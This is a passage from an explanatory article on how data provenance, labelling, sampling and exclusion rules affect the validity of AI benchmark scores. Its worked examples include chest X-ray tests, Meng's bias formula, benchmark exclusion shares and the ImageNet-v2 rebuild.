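# How data provenance and collection processes affect the validity of AI evaluation results

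## What data provenance is and how it enters an evaluation score

Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who or what produced them, and every step that changed or selected them. In AI evaluation, the data usually belong to a benchmark, a fixed set of test items (questions, images, records or tasks) with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. Hospitals, cameras, paid workers and sometimes other AI models produce the items, and a system's score depends on how the items were produced as well as on the system.

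Suppose researchers at a hospital test an AI system's ability to detect pneumonia on 1,000 chest X-rays. Each X-ray has a reference label, which is the answer that the scoring rule treats as correct. According to these labels, 200 of the X-rays show pneumonia and 800 do not. The system flags 140 of the 200 and clears 760 of the 800, so 900 of its 1,000 answers match the labels, and the researchers report an accuracy of 90%. They conclude that the system is skilled at diagnosing pneumonia. That skill is the construct, the ability or property that they mean the test to measure. A clinic in another town reads the result and expects the system to be right nine times in ten on its own patients. The target population is all the cases that a claim based on a score is meant to cover, and it includes the clinic's patients only if the researchers' claim extends to them.

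### From the patient to the percentage

Chest X-rays are ordered for different reasons, and at different stages of illness, for hospital inpatients than for outpatients. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* compares two Boston collections that differ in this way, MIMIC-CXR, which holds 377,110 X-rays of inpatients at one hospital, and VA-CXR, which holds 259,361 from the outpatient care of military veterans. If the invented hospital treats mostly advanced pneumonia, which is easier to see, the system will score better on its archive than it would on early cases.

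The researchers then choose 1,000 X-rays from the archive, and the share that show pneumonia affects the system's accuracy score. Suppose the system catches 70% of pneumonias and clears 95% of other patients. With 500 pneumonias in the set, its accuracy is 82.5%. With 40, its accuracy is 94%, but a rule that always answered "no pneumonia" would get 96%. Something similar happens in real studies. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested a product on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Its accuracy for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, was 98%. Only 21 of the patients had a pneumothorax visible on the X-ray, so always answering "none" would have scored 97.8%. The product's sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flagged, was 90%. This figure is more useful to a doctor, although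 with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 97%. The study also included only patients who had had a CT scan, and Basar and colleagues warn that such patients may be sicker than chest X-ray patients in general.

X-ray images also differ with the machine's detector and the software that processes them, and the four hospitals in that study used eight models of X-ray equipment from four manufacturers. Suppose the invented hospital uses a portable machine for patients too ill to stand, who also have pneumonia more often. A system could then score well by recognising images from the portable machine, while barely using what they show about the lungs. The look of those images would be a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the reference label in the test data but is not part of the construct. The textbook chapter *Datasets* retells an apocryphal story of the same kind,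 in which a classifier seemed to tell Russian tanks from American ones. The photos showed the Russian tanks on a cloudy day and the American ones on a sunny day. The accidental link is absent once the system is in use, so the test score is too high.

A person or program also has to supply the reference labels. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 X-rays that software labelled by picking keywords out of radiologists' reports. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats every label as a noisy measurement of a true label that nobody observes directly. If the radiologist in the invented case mislabelled 50 of the 1,000 X-rays, a perfect system would score 95%, and a system that copied the radiologist's mistakes would score 100%.

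An example from dentistry shows how much the source of a label can matter. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the root of a tooth. In 34 of them, the label was a human reading of the same image the system saw, or its basis could not be established. They cite two published sensitivities for one commercial platform, 92.3% against readers of the same image and 47.9% against a three-dimensional scan read blind. A better instrument does not solve the problem by itself, though. A CT scan shows nodules too small to appear on any chest X-ray, and a system that reads X-rays would be marked wrong for missing them. Basar and colleagues therefore counted only abnormalities that CT confirmed and that radiologists also judged visible on the X-ray. That choice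 is reasonable, and it means their figures describe the detection of visible disease.

Test makers usually remove some items before finalizing a test. Suppose the invented team had collected 1,200 X-rays and dropped 200 as blurred or disputed, and the system would have got 120 of those 200 right. It would then score 85% on the full set (1,020 of 1,200), compared with 90% on the X-rays the team kept (900 of 1,000). In *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method*, at least three radiologists looked at each chest X-ray, and the team excluded 159,491 because at least one reader thought the description did not fit the image. A rule like that removes wrong labels, but it probably also removes hard cases, since experts tend to disagree on those.

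Finally, the scoring rule turns the system's output into right and wrong answers. Most such systems produce a probability, and somebody sets the threshold above which it counts as "pneumonia". With a lower threshold, the invented system might flag 170 of the 200 pneumonias and clear only 720 of the 800 other patients. It would then miss 30 pneumonias instead of 60, but its accuracy would drop from 90% to 89%. Basar and colleagues kept the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50 but added their own requirement that the box drawn by the software sit on the abnormality. They counted a correct diagnosis with a misplaced box as a false alarm.

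The score also depends on what happens to the data after release. If the hospital had put its X-rays online and the developer had trained the system on them, the system could score well because it had already seen the answers. This is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data.

Benchmarks for language models pass through the same stages, but their data comes from exam boards and websites instead of wards. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 of these benchmarks. Of these, 43.3% used new items written by hand, 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% used items generated by a language model, with many combining these methods. About one in eight relied entirely on whatever datasets were easy to get. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition taken without calculators.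 Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a score on them is poor evidence of how well a model solves problems with large numbers. The review's percentages are approximate, because agreement was only moderate when a second expert recoded 46 of the articles (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) expresses the score of a method F as S(F; B, Π, T, C), where B is the construction of the benchmark, Π the evaluation protocol, T the procedure for selecting and tuning the model, and C the resources allowed. Leaderboards usually print S next to F. Data provenance mostly falls under B, which covers how the benchmark's makers obtained the data, sampled the scenes and defined the target, and which metric they chose.

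### Error that more data does not remove

A score from 1,000 X-rays would change somewhat if the researchers drew another 1,000 from the same archive. The standard error for an accuracy p on n items is √(p(1−p)/n). At 90% accuracy on 1,000 X-rays, this is just under one percentage point, so a 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%. With 100,000 X-rays, the interval shrinks to about 89.8% to 90.2%. This is random error, which researchers can reduce by paying for more data.

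But the archive may hold only inpatients, and the system may manage only 82% on outpatients. Drawing 100,000 inpatient X-rays then makes the researchers more certain of a score that is still eight points too high for the clinic. Survey statisticians call this coverage error, a mismatch between the target population and the list from which they sample. In *TED-On*, Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) describe it with the rest of the survey researchers' framework and stress that it exists before anyone draws a sample. The standard example, which *balance* (2023) repeats, is a magazine's election poll that sampled 10 million people and still got the result wrong because its list of names did not match the voters.

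Whether new data helps depends on which stage went wrong. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical engineer whose smile detector fails more often on women. She adds pictures of women to the training data, and the detector improves. Her colleague tries the same fix on a system that underrates female job candidates, but adding records of women has no effect because his labels are biased human ratings. The example is about training data, but the same distinction applies to test data. In the invented archive, adding outpatient X-rays would fill the gap, but no number of extra X-rays would correct labels from a keyword search that keeps making the same mistake. Random labeling errors don't cancel out either. If 5% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a perfect system scores about 95% however large the test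 is.

### Reproducible, stable, valid

People who call a score "reliable" may mean any of three things. A score is reproducible if another team, running the same system on the same 1,000 files with the same rule, also gets 900 right. It is stable if it hardly moves when something changes that shouldn't matter, such as which 1,000 X-rays the team drew from the archive or which radiologist wrote the labels. It is valid if it measures what the researchers think it measures. At the invented hospital, the score of a system that recognises the portable machine would be reproducible and stable, but not valid.

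In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) distinguish precision, which covers reproducibility and reliability, from validity, which is how closely an evaluation measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds that consistent scoring and construct validity are both necessary, so a good choice of subject cannot make up for raters who contradict each other. Of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% had some evidence of construct validity.

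Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct it is said to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes from psychology the view that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. In the paper's hypothetical example, a system's success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is fair evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, 90% on the 1,000 X-rays is good evidence that the system agrees with the hospital's labels on that hospital's patients, but weaker evidence of diagnostic skill.

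External validity is the degree to which a result holds for data, places or people outside the test. A result can have construct validity without external validity. For example, a system may detect pneumonia from the state of the lungs at its home hospital but do badly on images from another hospital's scanners. Researchers classify the two differently. Raji and colleagues class construct validity as an issue of external validity, Bean and colleagues treat construct validity as a category that includes most other kinds, and Salaudeen and colleagues separate the two. Separating them makes it easier to say what has gone wrong.

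Researchers can test for construct validity, but only indirectly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates the classic method with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical ability, models' scores on one should correlate more strongly with their scores on the other than with their scores on geography trivia. If all the scores correlate equally with one another, they may reflect only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

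### Where the concern came from

Historians have long asked who wrote a document, when and for what purpose, a practice called source criticism. Archivists similarly keep the papers of one office together because a letter is easier to interpret beside the files it came from. Psychologists faced a related problem when they wanted to test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl first formulated construct validity in 1955 to address this problem.

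In the 1980s, when many people distrusted AI's promises, DARPA, the American military's research agency, was funding speech recognition, and its programme manager Charles Wayne wanted results that funders could check. Raji and colleagues trace today's benchmarks to the arrangement that followed, in which competitors worked from the same public data and a referee scored their entries. Record-keeping was uneven from the start. TIMIT, a speech dataset first released in 1988, was documented well enough for *Datasets* to report that its 630 speakers were mostly Texas Instruments employees and that 70% were men. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mixed the writing of census employees with that of high-school students, but the exact procedure was lost until two researchers reconstructed it in 2019 by matching images.

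Around 2020 researchers began to study the histories of datasets for their own sake. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) argued that once a dataset is established, its users forget the choices behind it and treat it as neutral. They proposed to study how developers justify those choices, what conditions developers work under and how certain benchmarks gain authority, partly by interviewing the people who built them. Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021) published a critical history of ImageNet, the image collection used to develop much of modern computer vision, in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*. Raji and colleagues examined what scores mean and argued that no finite dataset can represent "general" vision or language ability.

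Provenance records have often stayed thin. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 critical studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and reported that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark's data was made. In January 2026 the American standards agency NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmark evaluations of language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

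## What theory says about scores and the way test data were made

### A score as a measurement

Nobody can observe a person's socioeconomic status directly, so social scientists infer it from things they can observe, such as income. They call the rule that connects the two a measurement model, which always involves assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this approach to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*, which asks researchers to state and test the assumptions behind a measurement before anyone uses the numbers.

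Even measuring height requires assumptions about error. If a person's true height is h, each ruler reading is h + ε, where ε is the error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. On dating sites, however, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. The average of a million profiles would therefore be too high, and the gap between men and women would be too wide. Someone who had only the list of heights, and did not know where it came from, could not detect either problem.

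A measurement can also be wrong when every record is accurate. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system counted all the wages that reached a claimant's account within one month as that month's income, even when they included two months' pay. A worker who got a £1,000 monthly salary on 30 March and again on 29 April therefore seemed to earn £2,000 a month, and the system cut the worker's benefits.

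The invented hospital's 90% score depends on similar assumptions about the labels, the portable machine and the clinic's patients. Researchers can check whether such a score agrees with another measure of the same construct, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this check works only if someone has properly validated the other measure. Two pneumonia benchmarks would agree closely if the same keyword software had labelled both, even if the software was often wrong.

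How much a user has to assume also depends on the claim, as with the Olympiad problems. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A flawed test can still support a narrow claim. For example, a developer may claim only that a model can answer questions like those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The developer then has to show that GPQA covers the three subjects fairly and that the result holds for similar questions elsewhere.

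Salaudeen and colleagues also side with psychometricians who think a test can be valid for predicting a useful outcome even if nobody can say which ability it measures. This position is practical, but it makes the origin of the data more important, because without knowing why a score predicts an outcome, evaluators can't tell which changes in the data would stop it from doing so.

### The error of a sample that is not random

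Bean and colleagues point out that the items in a benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. If the sample were random, the standard error would show how far off the score is likely to be. But benchmark makers often use whatever items they can get. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives a formula for the error of any sample, random or not.

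Suppose the population has N items and the benchmark holds n of them, a fraction f = n/N. For each item, let G be 1 if the system answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and let R be 1 if the item is in the benchmark and 0 if it is not. The benchmark accuracy is the population average of R × G divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the true accuracy, the average of G, leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)). The result is

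error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being in the benchmark and being answered correctly, and σ is the standard deviation of G. The formula is pure algebra and needs no assumption about how anyone chose the items. It does require the recorded values to be right, so it does not cover errors in the reference labels.

For example, suppose a health service stores a million chest X-rays, and an AI system reads 80% of them correctly. Half of the million X-rays go into a benchmark. Those the system reads correctly had about a 51% chance of being included, and the others 45%, perhaps because staff skipped some blurred images. This small difference gives a ρ of 0.05. Since f is one half, the middle term is 1, and σ is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. The error is 0.05 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.02, so the system scores 82% on the benchmark instead of 80%.

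The usual 95% interval for half a million items would run from 81.9% to 82.1%, which makes the wrong answer look almost certain. A random sample of only 400 X-rays has a standard error of two points, as large as the benchmark's error. With 1,000 random X-rays the standard error is 1.3 points, so this sample would usually be closer to the truth than the 500,000. Meng expresses the comparison as an effective sample size, which for a large population is at most about

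f/(1−f) × 1/ρ²

In the example this is 1 × 1/0.0025 = 400.

Meng's own example is the 2016 American presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to appear in the data. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Random sampling prevents it because chance produces only tiny correlations, of around 1/√N, which shrink as the population grows, while correlations caused by people's habits or a hospital's routines need not shrink.

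Nobody can calculate the formula's ρ from the benchmark alone, because every item in it has R = 1. Meng could calculate ρ only after the votes had been counted. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) similarly calculates ρ for a global Covid survey by comparing the survey with outside figures, so any error in those figures carries over into ρ.

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested this on PRISM, a public collection of conversations with language models. Users had rated every response from 1 to 100, so the true average was known. The researchers drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others. Something similar can happen at a company whose reviewers mostly see conversations that drew a complaint. When the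 sample held 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion in the sample was only 0.029 in magnitude, but by Meng's formula that shifts the average by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The bias persisted in larger samples, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

The PRISM test also shows a weakness of ρ as a measure of data quality. If the bias stays the same while the sample grows from 5% to 20% of the population, ρ rises from 0.029 to about 0.06, even though the responses are chosen in the same way. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply in a dispute over two huge surveys that overestimated Covid vaccination in the United States, accepts that a higher correlation need not mean worse sampling. It also objects that the framework leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias and does not show whether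 a survey is good enough for a particular purpose, such as following a trend. Meng agrees at least that quality depends on the purpose, since the same data can be excellent for one study and useless for another.

A small random sample can also correct a large biased source. Suppose an AI model grades 10,000 answers and marks 90% of them as correct. Experts then check 400 of those answers, drawn at random, and find that the AI's figure for the 400 is six percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 84%. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, review such methods for economists. The methods work even if the AI's errors are heavily biased, because the experts measure the errors instead of assuming they are small. But if the 400 answers were ones that users had complained about, the correction would fit those answers and could be wrong for the rest. Kawano and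 colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators draw the items they label at random, with known probabilities.

### When a rule removes part of the population

Biased scores can still rank two systems correctly if the benchmark inflates both scores by the same amount. Meng's formula also applies to the gap between the scores if G is the difference between the two systems' results on an item. The measured gap is then wrong only to the extent that an item's inclusion in the benchmark correlates with that difference.

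Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, works out what happens to a lead when a fixed rule has removed part of the population. For example, the makers of tests for search engines keep only topics for which assessors have judged enough documents relevant. An excluded topic had no chance of getting in, so giving more weight to some of the kept topics cannot make up for its absence. (Li treats filters that depend on AI models' answers separately.)

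Suppose a rule excludes a share W of all the queries in the target population. Let Δ_kept be the average score of system A minus that of system B on the kept queries, and let Δ_excluded be the same difference on the excluded ones. Each system's average over all queries is a weighted average of its scores on the two parts, with weights 1−W and W. Subtracting B's average from A's gives

Δ_target = (1−W) × Δ_kept + W × Δ_excluded

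If the rule excludes 60% of the queries and A leads B by 2 points on the rest, the remaining queries contribute 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points to A's overall lead. B is ahead overall if it leads by more than 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 points on the excluded queries. If B leads by 3 points there, it is ahead overall by 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1 point.

Li states the break-even point as a change between the two parts:

c* = |Δ_kept| / W

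In the example, c* is 2/0.6 = 3.33 points, which is the same condition because going from A leading by 2 to B leading by 1.33 is a change of 3.33. A reader who mistook c* for the lead B needs on the excluded queries would think the ranking much safer than it is. The lead B needs depends heavily on the share of queries excluded. It would be 8 points if the rule had removed 20% of the queries, and about a tenth of a point if it had removed 95%.

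Once W is above one half, no lead on the kept data can guarantee which system is ahead on the full data. Even if A got every kept query right and B got every one wrong, B could do the reverse on the excluded 60% and win by 20 points overall. Real systems seldom differ so much, and a user may reasonably assume a gap of at most, say, 5 points either way on the excluded part. With A's 2-point lead on the kept data and 60% excluded, the overall result could still be anywhere from B ahead by 2.2 points to A ahead by 3.8.

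The break-even formula can fail when a rule removes possible answers instead of whole queries. In link prediction, a system receives an incomplete fact, such as "Paris is the capital of …", and ranks every entry in a database as a possible answer. If a benchmark keeps only half of the database, the query can stay the same, but the system has fewer wrong candidates to beat. The formula still works for AUC, a common measure of the share of wrong candidates that a system ranks below the right answer. AUC is an average over candidates, so for each query it splits into a kept part and an excluded part as before. W is then the average excluded share, and queries that lost more candidates get more weight.

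Researchers more often rank these systems by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average over questions of 1 divided by the right answer's position. Suppose one wrong candidate from the kept part and one from the excluded part rank above the right answer. The right answer is then second within each part, scoring 1/2, but third overall, scoring 1/3. Li uses two questions, each with three kept and three excluded wrong candidates, to show that this can change the order of systems.

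| System | Question 1: wrong candidates above the answer (kept, excluded) | Question 2: the same | MRR, kept | MRR, excluded | MRR, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

X leads Z by as much as Y does, both on the kept candidates and on the excluded ones. When all the candidates are ranked together, Y still beats Z but X loses to Z. The differences on the two parts therefore do not determine the overall order, so no break-even number can be calculated. Hits@k, the share of queries with the right answer among the top k, has the same problem. If a rule removes whole queries instead of candidates, both measures are ordinary averages over queries and the break-even formula works.

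### What ten benchmarks leave out

Li measured the excluded share in ten widely reused benchmarks with a tool called ScopeCard. To avoid cherry-picking, Li chose the benchmarks used by one well-known study or suite in each field and fixed the list before inspecting any of them. Li could compare seven of the ten with the populations they were drawn from.

| Benchmark | Task | Unit counted | Share excluded |
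|---|---|---|---|
| ogbl-citation2 | predicting citations | papers from 2019 | 20.25% |
| WN18RR | completing facts about words | word meanings | 63.4% |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | searching text passages | topics | 73.0% |
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | searching text passages | topics | 78.5% |
| YAGO3-10 | completing general facts | entities | 95.4% |
| Gowalla | recommending places | user–item pairs | 99.11% |
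| Amazon-Book | recommending books | user–item pairs | 99.97% |

The original population was unavailable for the other three datasets. FB15k-237 came from a 2013 copy of the Freebase database that nobody distributes any more, reconstructing the population for ogbl-collab would require an outside list of authors, and Yelp's terms of use restrict access to the raw data for Yelp2018.

The documentation was often incomplete or wrong. Published sources were enough to determine the construction rule for three of the ten, and five releases had undocumented restrictions or did not match their stated rules. For instance, ogbl-citation2 tests a 2019 paper only if it cites at least six other papers in the collection, and Li found no mention of this restriction in the sources searched. WN18RR inherited its entries from an older benchmark, WN18. Applying WN18's stated rule produces a list that differs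 greatly from the real one, with only 15% of the entries in either list appearing in both.

The percentages cannot be ranked against each other because each row counts a different unit. A recommendation benchmark that keeps a tenth of the users and a tenth of the items keeps only one user-item pair in a hundred, so removing 99% of the pairs is less drastic than it sounds. Li chose the ten benchmarks because researchers often reuse them, so they do not represent benchmarks in general. None of them tests general language models.

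An item can also be missing from a benchmark without having been excluded. If the makers drew the benchmark at random, every missing item had a chance of getting in, and W is zero however small the benchmark is. The released files can look identical whether the missing items were excluded or just not drawn, so telling the two cases apart requires a record of how the makers chose the items. Li could calculate W for the seven because their test procedures rank or query only what is in the release, so a missing unit can never appear in the test.

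### One case where the missing part could be measured

A large excluded share means that a ranking could be wrong, not that it is. Li could check this for WN18RR because its source, WordNet, is still available. WordNet is a database of English that groups words with the same meaning and records relations between the groups, such as a dog being a kind of canine. For the 11 relations in WN18RR, WordNet has 112,199 groups, and the benchmark covers 41,105. The other 71,094 are more obscure. About half of them have only one recorded link in the training data, compared with 8% of the groups that the benchmark kept.

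Li trained five link-prediction models on the larger database and added a baseline that guesses popular answers, which gives 15 pairs of systems. Each system answered the benchmark's 6,266 test queries. Li scored the answers against the benchmark's own candidates and then against all the candidates in the larger database. The systems and queries were the same both times, so any change in the systems' order came from the added candidates.

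One of the 15 pairs of models changed order. On the benchmark's candidates, DistMult led ConvE by 0.57 points of AUC on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.11 to 1.03). On all candidates, ConvE led by 1.04 points (0.55 to 1.53). DistMult's lead fell by 2.53 points between the kept and the excluded candidates, which exceeded the break-even change of 0.90 points.

This is weak evidence that exclusion often changes rankings. Li did not adjust the intervals for making 15 comparisons, so one reversal could be partly luck. The reversal also disappeared when Li reweighted the excluded groups to have as many links as the kept ones. DistMult was then ahead by 0.34 points, with an interval that included zero. But the unweighted result still matters to someone who wants to complete WordNet as it is, including its obscure words. By MRR, DistMult led on both sets of candidates. The choice of measure mattered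 more than the exclusion did, since AUC and MRR ordered 6 of the 15 pairs differently on the benchmark's own candidates.

Li's earlier studies in biology had mixed results. In tests that involved predicting where cells chemically modify proteins, a change to a model improved its results on the benchmark but worsened them on a reconstructed set of negative examples in seven of eight tasks. In a test that involved predicting which drugs bind to which proteins, every model did worse on the excluded negative examples, but the ranking of the two trained models did not change.

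### Data that nobody has labelled

None of these formulas can show how a system performs on data that nobody has labelled, because Meng's ρ and Li's Δ_excluded both depend on results outside the benchmark. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, prove a general version of this limit. Two possible worlds could produce exactly the same benchmark data even if B leads by 1 point on the excluded queries in the first and by 3 in the second. Any method of analysis must then give the same answer in both worlds, but with A's 2-point lead and 60% excluded, A is the better system in the first world and B in the second. More data from the same source, a more powerful computer or a better AI analyst would not help.

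Researchers can assume a limit on how much the two systems could differ on the excluded data, or make another such assumption. They can also report a range or restrict the claim to the data that the benchmark kept. The most direct solution is to label a random sample of the excluded data, and c* helps determine how large that sample must be. Suppose A and B get different results on 10% of the excluded queries. Labelling about 2,200 of these queries at random would reduce the 95% margin of error on the difference between the systems to 1.33 points. If the two systems tied on that sample, the margin would be just small enough to preserve A's overall lead.

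This works for systems that can process new items, such as search engines that read text. Some recommendation and link-prediction models learn a separate set of numbers for each item in their training data, so they cannot make predictions about items outside that data. To measure such models on the excluded part, researchers have to retrain them with that part included, as Li did with WordNet.

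## Test sets rebuilt by the original procedure

Researchers can also get results from outside a benchmark by building it a second time. They follow the recorded collection procedure as closely as they can, test the same systems on the new items, and try to explain any change in score. They can do this only if the original makers left a good provenance record.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the change into three parts. Let S be a system's score on the old test and A its accuracy on everything the old procedure could have collected. Let S′ and A′ be the same quantities for the new test. Then

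S − S′ = (S − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − S′)

S − A is the adaptivity gap, which is positive if developers have tuned their systems to the items in the old test. A − A′ is the distribution gap, which is positive if the second round of collection produced harder items. A′ − S′ is sampling error, which is about one percentage point for a test of 10,000 items.

Researchers observe only S and S′, so they cannot tell from one system's drop whether tuning or harder items caused it. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many systems from different years. Later systems came after more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if tuning explained the drop, their gains over earlier systems should have shrunk or vanished on the new test.

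### Building ImageNet twice

ImageNet's makers took 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne", from WordNet. They entered each class's names into image search engines, in several languages, and used the class as the proposed label for every image returned. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a description of one class and a grid of candidate images, and selected every image that contained the object. The makers kept an image if a convincing majority of the workers who saw it selected it.

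Recht and colleagues call the share of workers who select an image its selection frequency. If seven of ten workers select a picture as a throne, its selection frequency is 70%. Images with a low frequency tend to be confusing or wrongly labelled.

For the new test set of 10,000 images, now known as ImageNet-v2, the team collected photos from Flickr, which had also supplied ImageNet, and used only those uploaded at around the same time as the originals. At least ten workers checked each candidate, in grids of 48 images with instructions close to the original ones. Each grid included at least six images from the old test set, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for old and new images together. The team then matched the selection frequencies of the two sets within each class. If 40% of the old goldfish images had a frequency between 60% and 80%, four of the ten new goldfish images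 came from that range.

Every system did worse on the new set, by 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed.

| System | Accuracy, old test | Accuracy, new test | Rank, old test | Rank, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
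| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Tuning to the old test would produce the opposite pattern, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder. They could not rule out tuning that had inflated every system's score by the same amount.

They found the same pattern with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original, and built a new test set of 2,000 images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and the best systems lost the least. People did about equally well on the old and new images, which suggests that the new ones were harder only for the systems.

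The team also built two easier versions of the new ImageNet test from the same Flickr candidates. One used images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the other used the ten images in each class that workers had selected most often.

| New test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old test | 73% | −11.8 points |
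| At least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from Flickr, and the team removed wrong labels from each by hand. Yet the average score varied by 14 points across the sets, about the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. A reader who knew only the source of the images and that workers had checked them could not have predicted which score to expect.

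However, systems scored lower on the set in the middle row than on the old test. That set should have been easier, because its average selection frequency was 85%, compared with 71% for the old test.

### How matching made the new images harder

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop in the matched set to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of what share of workers overall would select an image. The errors in these estimates average out to zero for any one image, but choosing images by their estimates leaves a net error across the chosen set.

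Suppose there are only two kinds of image, clear ones that 90% of all workers would select and unclear ones that 60% would select. An old test set has 900 clear images and 100 unclear ones. A pool of 1,000 unfiltered Flickr candidates has 300 clear images and 700 unclear ones. Ten workers look at each image, and the researchers match old images that exactly nine workers selected with candidates that exactly nine selected.

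A clear image has a 39% chance of getting nine votes out of ten, and an unclear one has a 4% chance. About 349 clear and 4 unclear images from the old test therefore get nine votes, so about 1% of this group is unclear. Among the candidates, about 116 clear and 28 unclear images get nine votes, so nearly 20% of this new group is unclear, which makes it harder than the old group despite the identical vote counts.

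Researchers need fresh votes to reveal the problem, because they chose the images to make the original votes match. Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers look at each image and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with a good record, but the average for the new images went from slightly above that of the old images to clearly below it.

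Adding workers per image reduces the bias slowly. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the matched set mixes images that have the intended frequencies with images that resemble the unfiltered candidates. The second group's share is k/(n + k), where n is the number of workers per image and k depends on how the frequencies are spread. With k = 4, the share is 29% for ten workers and still 9% for 40.

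The researchers then estimated how systems would have scored if the new images' true selection frequencies had matched those of the old ones. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points (± 1.0) to 3.6 points (± 1.5). This estimate relies on a statistical model of the true frequencies. Simply reweighting the new images by the 40 workers' votes left a drop of 5.7 points, but that method still has some of the same bias. Applying a standard correction for that bias reduced the drop to 4.6 points.

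The new survey differed from the first in pay and screening, but the bias also appeared in Recht and colleagues' own data, which those differences could not have affected. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original votes per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

Nobody knows what caused the remaining 3.6 points. Tuning to the old test could account for some of them, and so could further flaws in the rebuild. For example, the correction ignores that some workers select more images than others regardless of what the images show. The old images had also passed two rounds of checking, years apart, while the new ones had passed only one. After the correction, each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.01 points (± 0.09) on the new one. This is weaker evidence against tuning than the original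 1.1, but it still gives no sign that progress on ImageNet was confined to the old images.

### Confirming a label is easier than choosing one

A rebuilt test also copies any flaw in the original procedure. ImageNet's workers saw one proposed label and said whether it fitted the image, without knowing what the other 999 classes were. A worker may well accept a picture of a terrier shown under the label of a similar breed.

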